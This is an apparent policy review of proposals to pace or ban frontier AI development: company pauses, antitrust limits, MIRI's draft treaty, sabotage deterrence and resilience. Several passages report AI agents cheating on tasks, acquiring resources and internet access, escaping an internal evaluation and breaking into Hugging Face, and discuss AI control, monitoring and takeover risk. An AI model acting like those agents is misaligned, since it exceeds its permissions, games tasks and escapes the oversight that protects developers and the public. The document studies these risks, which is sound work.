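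OpenAI has made a more detailed proposal. Hours after Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They suggested perplexity, a measure closely related to pretraining loss, as one way to track capability. They also wrote that OpenAI, too, had delayed its next flagship model.

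This is close to Amodei's fifth principle. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI and credits competition with preventing a concentration of power. The company wants a limit that rises as safeguards improve. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants the laboratories to agree on such limits. That agreement might be illegal in the United States.

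### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering the justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, because competitors who all sell less can all charge more. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause takes the same form, since rival companies would be agreeing to hold back their products.

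The danger depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk differs between versions of the scheme:

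- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low, because the companies have made no agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement to pause together, a court might find it illegal per se.

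For a pause to be credible, companies need firm commitments, notices to one another, checks, and consequences for cheating. All of these are also evidence of an agreement, which makes the pause easier to challenge in court.

Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But companies that tested this in court would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

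Felstead describes two ways to reduce the antitrust risk. The first is for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have already opened an inquiry into collaboration among competitors, to issue guidance on when they would assess a safety pause under the rule of reason. Guidance would help, but it would not stop state attorneys general from suing. The second, cleaner solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

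Amodei's November proposal depends on Congress passing a law, the route Felstead had considered least likely in the near term. The chances of a law have improved since then. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses in January and that their leaders have joined calls for a bill, though the White House may resist. Until a law passes, companies can safely do little more than slow down separately.

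### Objections and replies

Agreements to slow down are suspect under antitrust law because they can protect the companies that make them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is similarly suspicious of Amodei. Karpf accepts that competition can produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. Even if Amodei is sincere, Karpf argues, society should not entrust him with so much power.

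The November principles partly address this, because they would let a government agency or licensed auditor block Anthropic's own training runs. The speed limit would also slow the leader more than its rivals, because it applies to models that advance the frontier. A company further behind could keep working at full speed until it caught up. A capability threshold could have the opposite effect if it held back new competitors while established companies kept their customers and revenue. Much depends on who sets the thresholds, and Karpf's objection is a good reason not to leave that to the companies.

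The mathematician Olle Häggström argued in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic has slowed down too little. He supposed, optimistically, that six more generations of models would follow the start of full recursive self-improvement before AI became critically capable. Six waits of 14 days would total only 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

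Even these totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If that model doubles their speed and the new one would quadruple it, the company loses only half of each waiting period. The company loses more of it when each model is far better than the last, which is the situation Amodei fears most.

He replies that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor. He also considers the six-week pretraining delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, no company can wait much longer alone, which supports his case for a law. The same problem arises internationally. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Slowing down by a year or two could use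 up that lead unless China also slowed down or export controls on chips held it back. Amodei wants to pursue both.

All of this assumes that developers would use the extra time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these faults directly. He can also point to Anthropic, which has used its delay to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its systems and to move dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security. It is now moving more than 100 others.

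In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that good management and moderate caution are enough. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz objects that he asserts this without arguing for it. Anthropic races to stay ahead so that it can set an example on safety, but Mowshowitz considers even its standards "woefully inadequate". The security repairs make it harder to steal or misuse a model, but they are not evidence that researchers are learning to build one that people can reliably correct.

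Another defence of slowing down is that making AI safe takes time, though time alone is not enough. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports restraint but rejects the idea that researchers should largely give up on technical safety work. On this view, a slowdown is worth having even if it might not be long enough, as long as developers will stop if the safety work fails. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic would have to make that judgment about its own products while competing to sell them.

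## The case for banning superintelligence by treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, believe that nobody can build superintelligence safely with present methods, and they want governments to stop companies from trying. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Lawfare). If they are right, tests, licences and waiting periods cannot keep such a system under control, and the shared rule has to be a ban on building it.

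### Why supporters say nobody should build it

The case for a ban starts from the claim that superintelligence is possible and may be close. No law of physics keeps machines below human intelligence, and leading AI companies say they are trying to surpass it. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's researchers write that they would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, suggests that most people worry less than Yudkowsky because they don't really believe anyone will build superintelligence, rather than because they expect it to go well.

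Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that developers cannot choose what such a system will want, because engineers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. MIRI's technical governance team explains that training sets up to trillions of weights, which nobody can edit by hand to install a particular goal (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). As evidence, the team points out that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still trick leading models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and the models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users. These faults are a bad sign if developers have only a few years to solve the harder problem, though they don't prove that it can't be solved.

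On this view, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would take power away from people. It might kill them deliberately, to stop them building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* calls this the weakest part of the argument, saying that the book wildly overestimates how much AI would transform the world and underestimates how easily people could keep control. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book supports an extraordinary claim with thought experiments instead of the extraordinary evidence it needs.

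*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) cites evidence that has emerged since the book came out. In the summer of 2026, swarms of OpenAI's agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. This supports the claim that training can produce goals nobody intended. It is much weaker evidence that a machine could overpower humanity, because people stopped those agents.

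The argument against milder regulation is that people may get only one attempt at controlling superintelligence. Engineers normally learn from failures, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. A safety method that worked on every weaker model might then fail on the first superintelligence, and a regulator issuing licences would know no more than the developer about whether it would. Of the five links, they therefore deny sufficiency, since they think no rule that lets development continue would be enough.

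The Argument's reviewer agrees with about half of the book's case but finds its conclusions stronger than its arguments support. A reader who finds the book overconfident can still favour a ban. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify one. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A 10% chance of killing everyone equals about 800 million expected deaths. If strict licensing cut the chance to 1%, the figure would still be about 80 million. These probabilities are opinions about something that has never happened.

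### The Superintelligence Statement

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Under its proposal, governments would lift the ban only with "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it controllable. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, among the signatories. The institute has since counted 71,390 signatures. Its polling found 64% agreement with the Statement and 5% support for the status quo, according to Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

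The conditions let people sign whether they think scientists will solve the problem in five years or never. The Statement doesn't specify who would decide whether there was a consensus, or what governments should do about a country that ignored the ban. Signing therefore shows support for the principle, but not necessarily for inspections or the use of force.

Some legislators in the US and Britain have proposed bills to ban superintelligence, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). A national law would still leave developers in other countries free to continue.

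### How MIRI's draft agreement would work

MIRI's team presents its draft as one way to put the Statement's prohibition into practice. The draft depends on the United States and China acting together. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, the low end of Amodei's estimate of the American lead. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would develop advanced AI first, and MIRI's answer is to bind China by the same rule from the start.

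The draft limits both model training and chip ownership. It counts chips in units of Nvidia's H100, an AI processor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Training a model with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval |
| Training a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance disclosure of code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and use of approved techniques only |
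| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | A ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | A ban |
| Holding chips equal to more than 16 H100s | Placement in a declared site that inspectors monitor |

The chip limit helps enforce the training limit. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could therefore train a modest model but would struggle to train a prohibited one.

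These limits are far stricter than current law. The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. The draft allows owners to run those models, so people could keep using them. The team set the limit low because nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do, and because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same compute. An earlier draft treaty, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed the same ceiling, with regulation starting at 10²¹ FLOP.

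Better algorithms could still make the limits ineffective, so the draft restricts research too. The restrictions cover methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to train them across scattered small sites, and designs for more efficient AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to permit under supervision. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

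An executive council, initially the US and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, instead has a council of 15 states that decides most matters by majority. MIRI's two-member council reflects which countries lead in AI, but it gives each of them a veto. Inspecting a suspicious site requires the council's consent, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services, which MIRI expects both countries to use anyway.

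Members would generally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the agreement. Members could own large chip clusters under supervision, which would give other states a reason to join. If any state, member or not, appeared to be working toward superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters first.

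Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once. They sketch six stages:

1. The US and China promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They exchange confidential information about their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
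5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its effects on society.
6. The world builds it, using the solutions they have found.

In their draft, Yudkowsky and Soares advise against starting with smaller steps because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

The halt has no fixed end date. Before lifting it, governments might require that researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in giving AI the intended goals, and that experts agree the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments might also require strong protection against misuse and a single development project under global monitoring.

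### What the ban would cost

The team concedes that its plan would give up benefits from more capable AI, end the American lead, and cause losses for industry and financial markets. Inspectors who examine code and data could also leak secrets. The lost benefits could be very large. If, for illustration, unrestricted AI could prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, a 20-year halt would result in about 120 million deaths that AI could have prevented. The exemption for medical research would reduce that number, perhaps by a lot, but nobody knows how much medical progress depends on more capable general models.

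The most immediate obstacle is political. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the US nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. Neither country signed the September 2026 call for control at its launch, though it asks for far less than a halt. MIRI's *Summary* argues that political will often appears suddenly, for example after a crisis. The Hugging Face break-in was such a crisis, yet the White House accord that followed it contained only voluntary measures. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning.

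Waiting would also make the agreement harder to enforce. The team judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running, so inspectors could focus on the easier job of checking that nobody trained new ones. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress makes that judgment doubtful. A government could now obey every training limit while its existing models searched for better algorithms. Inspectors would have to monitor what those models were doing, which is more intrusive and, the team warns, could become impossible.

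### Objections to the ban

Banning research seems illiberal and hard to enforce. Under the draft treaty, states could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. The team admits that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but sees no other way to stop algorithms from improving. It estimates that top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical, so authorities could interview them and keep track of their jobs. But around 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and the team concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach. The ban would probably stop most work that needs large teams and many chips, but it could not reliably stop the rest.

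The same powers could serve an authoritarian government, since officials would track researchers and control the largest computers. Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control to limit abuse. Their comparison applies only if those few people could control a superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Readers who accept Yudkowsky and Soares's argument will instead weigh the risk of abuse against the risk of extinction.

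A halt could also last for decades. The team thinks five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that governments could end a long halt early. It also doubts that AI could quickly do the safety research, because a system capable enough to solve the problem might already be dangerous. To end the halt, scientists would have to agree that their methods work on a superintelligence without ever having tested them on one. They could study existing models and the small ones the draft allows, but a sceptic could always answer that these are too weak to prove anything. The halt might therefore last until someone broke it or governments decided to accept some remaining risk.

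Enforcement could start a war. MIRI argues that states which understood the danger would attack a rival's project even without an agreement, and that the agreement makes this less likely by giving them other options to try first, such as inspections, sanctions and a way to settle disputes. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified strike. An attacker would have to explain its aims publicly and stop once the threat had gone, and it could not seize territory or change the government.

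The draft's definitions weaken these protections. It presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a company that trained a model slightly over the threshold could give another state grounds to act. The council would review an attack, but because it works by consensus, the US or China could probably block a finding against itself. The draft also bases pre-emptive strikes on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack that occurs, and lawyers disagree about how far it lets a state strike first. A nuclear-armed state outside the agreement might respond to the bombing of its data centres as it would to any other attack.

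## The case against relying on shared rules

Critics of shared rules range from people who think advanced AI could kill everyone to people who think talk of superintelligence distracts from ordinary risks. Some expect rival states to refuse or break the rules. Others think restricting development is the wrong way to control AI, or that strict rules would give large companies and governments too much power.

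### Rivals who refuse or cheat

Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, asked what stood in the way of Anthropic's June proposal for a verified pause. Besides the need for checks in several countries, Anthropic had named three obstacles itself:

- Inspection regimes like the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took decades to build, and AI is moving too fast for that.
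- Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly carried on could take the lead.
- Chip designers and manufacturers would have to help, because access to chips would set the pace.

Goldstein also discusses China, which Anthropic's essay never mentions. He believes that the American lead comes mainly from better access to computing power, which China is determined to match. He also believes that China is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American advantage, but he gives no evidence for this view of its motives. Goldstein still wants companies to attempt a collective effort, even though success is unlikely.

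Others conclude that safety depends on staying ahead. A country with a lead can exercise some caution without falling behind, and can defend itself against whatever its rivals build. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the West must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones. Export controls on chips are meant to preserve the lead by denying rivals computing power.

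A lead is hard to keep, however. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot, a Chinese developer, of building its Kimi K3 model by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A White House official said Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Kimi K3 came close to the best American models and was potentially much cheaper to use. If the accusation is true, it supports the view that rivals will cheat, and it also shows that a company can lose part of its lead just by selling access to its model.

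The main reply is that whoever has the lead can still lose control of their own system. OpenAI was one of the world's leading developers when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A country that is nine months ahead can spend up to nine months on extra safety work before a rival catches up, but if it uses that time to extend its lead, its systems are no safer. People who want a lead for safety therefore need some rule that makes developers use it that way.

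### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A lead can also provoke a rival to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang works at Meta. They want to turn the urge to sabotage into a stable system of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

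Each state would watch its rivals' AI projects and warn them which kinds of work it would not tolerate. The main example is recursive self-improvement, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research on their own. If a state saw a rival start this, it would begin with covert sabotage, such as interfering with a training run. If the rival carried on, the state could move to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. This is meant to deter states from starting such projects, because they would expect others to wreck them.

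The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to show why the comparison is misleading. In a nuclear standoff, striking first is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attempt. If I is 1, D is 100 and the strike has a 50% chance of success, the prize must exceed 102. If the chance falls to 10%, the prize must exceed 910. Well-protected missiles therefore make it safer for both sides to wait.

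Waiting offers much less protection in an AI race. In this model, the winner dominates so completely that the loser can't retaliate, and if the winner loses control of its system, the loser suffers too. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that coming first brings total dominance. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the United States or China could get that far ahead, since the two are probably only months apart.

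Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that their scheme doesn't depend on retaliation. A state would attack before its rival succeeded, as the US has done to hold back Iran's nuclear programme. This answers the objection about second strikes, but it requires a state to recognise the danger in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the scheme's designers admit.

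In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft agreement, tests the scheme against seven conditions for successful deterrence. He argues that because AI speeds up AI research gradually, a state could approach the forbidden line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Even developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service knows less than they do. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state that can't yet detect violations can't credibly threaten to punish them.

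Abecassis also expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it. If a model is damaged, its developer can restore a saved copy and resume training. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the US and China sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on more slowly. He acknowledges that this is a small sample, and players in a game don't face the fear of a real war.

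Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that the threat of sabotage gives a determined state little reason to stop its AI programme. The state would lose about as much by stopping as it would from sabotage. If sabotage has a 90% chance of succeeding, a state that continues still has a 10% chance of gaining the advantage it wants. The attacker would have to add a further punishment, such as striking targets unrelated to AI, which makes war more likely.

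Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence is useful even if it only slows a rival down. The rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and if it ignored repeated warnings, others would know its intentions. They expect months or years to pass between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think warnings can work without being exact. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold.

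This is a reasonable case for deterrence as a brake, but it doesn't show that deterrence could last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles. States would then have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and doing nothing, even though the scheme was meant to let them start with small, deniable attacks.

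A leading country could also try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines ways to make its reassurances believable, including commitments that would harm the country if it broke them and hardware that prevents an AI system from having certain capabilities. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt this would be enough, since Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

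### Control through resilience

Countries would have less reason to race, or to attack the leader, if they could survive coming second. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the US deter conflict over AI by becoming more resilient instead of trying to win at any cost. Another RAND analysis suggests that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it were slightly better at withstanding AI-caused disruption.

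The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put resilience at the centre of a general theory of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Developers may improve their models quickly, but a hospital or a bank has to redesign its work and deal with regulators before it can use them. This gives people time to decide what AI may do. Narayanan and Kapoor think control rests mainly with the people and organisations that use AI, who will spend a growing share of their work supervising it.

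The authors oppose most "nonproliferation", their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI. It includes requiring licences to build models, controlling exports, and banning models whose weights anyone can download. They doubt such limits would last, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. As costs fall, governments would have to watch ever smaller developers to enforce the same limit.

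They also warn that these limits create single points of failure. If many products rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it in all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relies on keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands may also be unprepared when someone steals one. A barrier with a 5% chance of failing each year, for example, has about a 40% chance of failing within a decade.

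Resilience means preparing for harm as well as trying to prevent it. Governments could set up early-warning systems, protect whistleblowers and require reports of failures. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan add AI-assisted security tests for hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The screening would help against bioterrorists whether or not they use AI. They cite programs that automatically search software for flaws and have far outperformed people for years. Anyone can download these programs, yet they became mainly defensive tools because defenders have better access to the systems they are testing.

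The July break-in is a more recent example. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. The Trump administration had made the companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release, so a restriction meant to stop attackers hampered a defender. However, the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, so better rules on internal testing might have prevented the break-in.

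### What the authors have said since the agent incidents

The 2025 essay focused on what happens after release, but OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal evaluation. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit that they paid too little attention to development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

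They maintain that known methods would have prevented the break-in. They favour investing in AI control, meaning technical measures that limit and monitor what agents can do even if training has given them the wrong goals. They expect this to achieve more than extra work on the goals themselves. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they see standards for how companies organise their safety work as a key way to manage the pace of frontier AI development. They also argue that the incidents support their belief that warnings will come early, because the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. This is fair evidence about 2026 systems, but a more capable agent might be much better at hiding its actions.

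Narayanan had already qualified the theory in July, when he said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that it holds "unless and until" there is a break with past patterns, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. In a September post, he argued that a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, is a better target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence. He thinks people can stay in control without checking every task, as long as they take part at enough points in the process, but a closed loop would remove those points.

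By this stage, one of the best-known critics of restricting development was suggesting where to apply a restriction, though he and his colleagues still focused mainly on resilience. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that slowing down can provide valuable time but that resilience "must become central". They doubt that self-improvement is close, partly because expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced in their tests. Those rejections are less reassuring given METR's finding that AI is nearly doubling the speed of Anthropic's progress, because an AI system can greatly speed up a laboratory's research without being able to write a good paper alone.

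Some advocates of resilience acknowledged in 2025 that some of the measures they favour, including open models and competition between developers, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Better software security helps a hospital survive a cyberattack, but it does little to stop an AI system that is designing its successors inside a laboratory. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom they replied in a May 2026 essay, thinks AI justifies extraordinary government action because even its developers can't foresee some of its dangers.

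Political will is also a problem for resilience. Protecting thousands of hospitals and power companies requires new laws, funding and cooperation between agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little of this. Regulating a few frontier developers may be easier. Resilience is better as a backup for shared rules than as a replacement, particularly if rules can slow development while hospitals and power companies strengthen their defenses.

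### Who gains power from strict rules

Rules can entrench the companies they are supposed to restrain. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, technology blogger Rod Trent (2026) calls an agreement between AI companies to limit their progress "a cartel with a chaplain". He accepts that swarms of agents and recursive self-improvement are real dangers, but objects that the proposed remedies always favour companies that can afford lawyers and auditors. He quotes David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, calling Anthropic's approach a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) similarly criticises technology leaders for suggesting that only they can protect humanity from what they are building.

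Trent says New York's RAISE Act and similar bills were written around training runs that cost $100 million, a trivial sum for Anthropic but enough to ruin a start-up. This is a better argument for such a threshold than against it, because rules that apply only above that level exempt start-ups that can't afford such a run.

The burden of compliance is heavier for companies just above a threshold than for much larger ones. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. Legislators could reduce the larger company's advantage by increasing the duties gradually with size. But if small developers became able to build dangerous models, legislators would have to regulate them too or leave the danger unregulated.

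Regulation can also slow useful work by putting very different activities into one category. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of insurance, where a law that calls the whole field "high-risk" treats software that reads scanned forms like software that decides claims. But they reject the idea that regulation and innovation are simply opposed, and credit the US aviation regulator's 2016 rules with encouraging businesses to adopt small drones. Their insurance example applies to laws on the use of AI, such as the parts of the EU's AI Act that legislators have postponed. It is much less relevant to a safety test for a few frontier models.

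Kapoor and Narayanan worry more that emergency powers will become permanent. They argue that to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would need to license new models and restrict open ones, and might end up controlling which research people can publish. In the 1990s, the US government treated encryption, a technology that protects people, mainly as a threat. It restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions later removed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

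The authors regard a measure as more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

- It restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened.
- It burdens people who would not be directly responsible for the harm.
- It relies on executive power instead of the normal process of making laws.

By these standards, a statute requiring frontier developers to prove that they can shut down their models is fairly moderate. It would apply before any harm occurs, but it restricts the people who would be responsible for a loss of control, and a legislature would have to pass it. A ban on publishing research is harder to defend, because it restricts many people who will never train a frontier model.

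Recent events show why critics distrust executive power over AI. According to Goldstein, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns it did not define. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, the policy analyst Dean Ball said that the US government generally can't collect Americans' private data without a warrant but can often acquire data in other ways. A government with special access to the most capable models could analyse much more of that data.

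Supporters of strict rules reply that lawmakers can restrain inspectors as well as developers. A statute can define what inspectors may demand, punish them for leaking secrets and let companies challenge their orders in court. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring the executive branch to get Congress's approval before using AI in certain high-risk ways. This requirement would guard against a government that controls private AI while exempting its own.

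A world body would be harder to restrain, because it would answer to governments instead of voters. Its members could limit it to setting standards and checking compliance, as the September call for control suggests, and leave licensing to national regulators. But safeguards against abusive inspections can also help countries cheat. For example, the veto over inspections in MIRI's draft agreement would protect the US and China from harassment but also let them hide violations.

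### Where the objections conflict

The three objections can't be combined into a single alternative. Those who want to keep a national lead need a strong and often secretive state to enforce export controls and spy on rivals. Deterrence by sabotage also requires governments to hold back their own developers. People who fear state power have at least as much reason to oppose these measures as to oppose a licensing law that a legislature has debated in public. Those who want to keep the American lead see the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic as a defence of it, while those who fear state power see the order as an abuse.

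Resilience also conflicts with the pursuit of a lead. If everyone can download a capable model, a hospital can use it for defence, but a foreign army can also study it. Keeping the best models in a few guarded laboratories makes the country's safety depend on those laboratories, the single point of failure that Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid. Like critics of state power, Narayanan and Kapoor want more developers and fewer permission requirements, but their plans depend on a government competent enough to fund and coordinate defences across society.

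Even the two strategic proposals conflict with each other. A leader that wants to keep its advantage will protect its data centres against attack, but deterrence works only if the data centres remain vulnerable. If deterrence succeeds, the leader can't use its lead to race to superintelligence.

Deterrence also resembles shared rules in some ways, although it is listed as an alternative to them. It would forbid every state from letting AI systems improve themselves without supervision, with sabotage as the penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to push states toward inspections and enforceable agreements, because a government needs to know what its rivals are doing before it can decide whether to attack.

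## Whether obeying the rules would keep AI under control

If every frontier developer tested its models, kept people overseeing them and reported whatever went wrong, dangerous behaviour would probably become rarer, and outsiders would hear about more of it. But on present evidence, nobody could be confident that people could still stop or correct a much more capable system.

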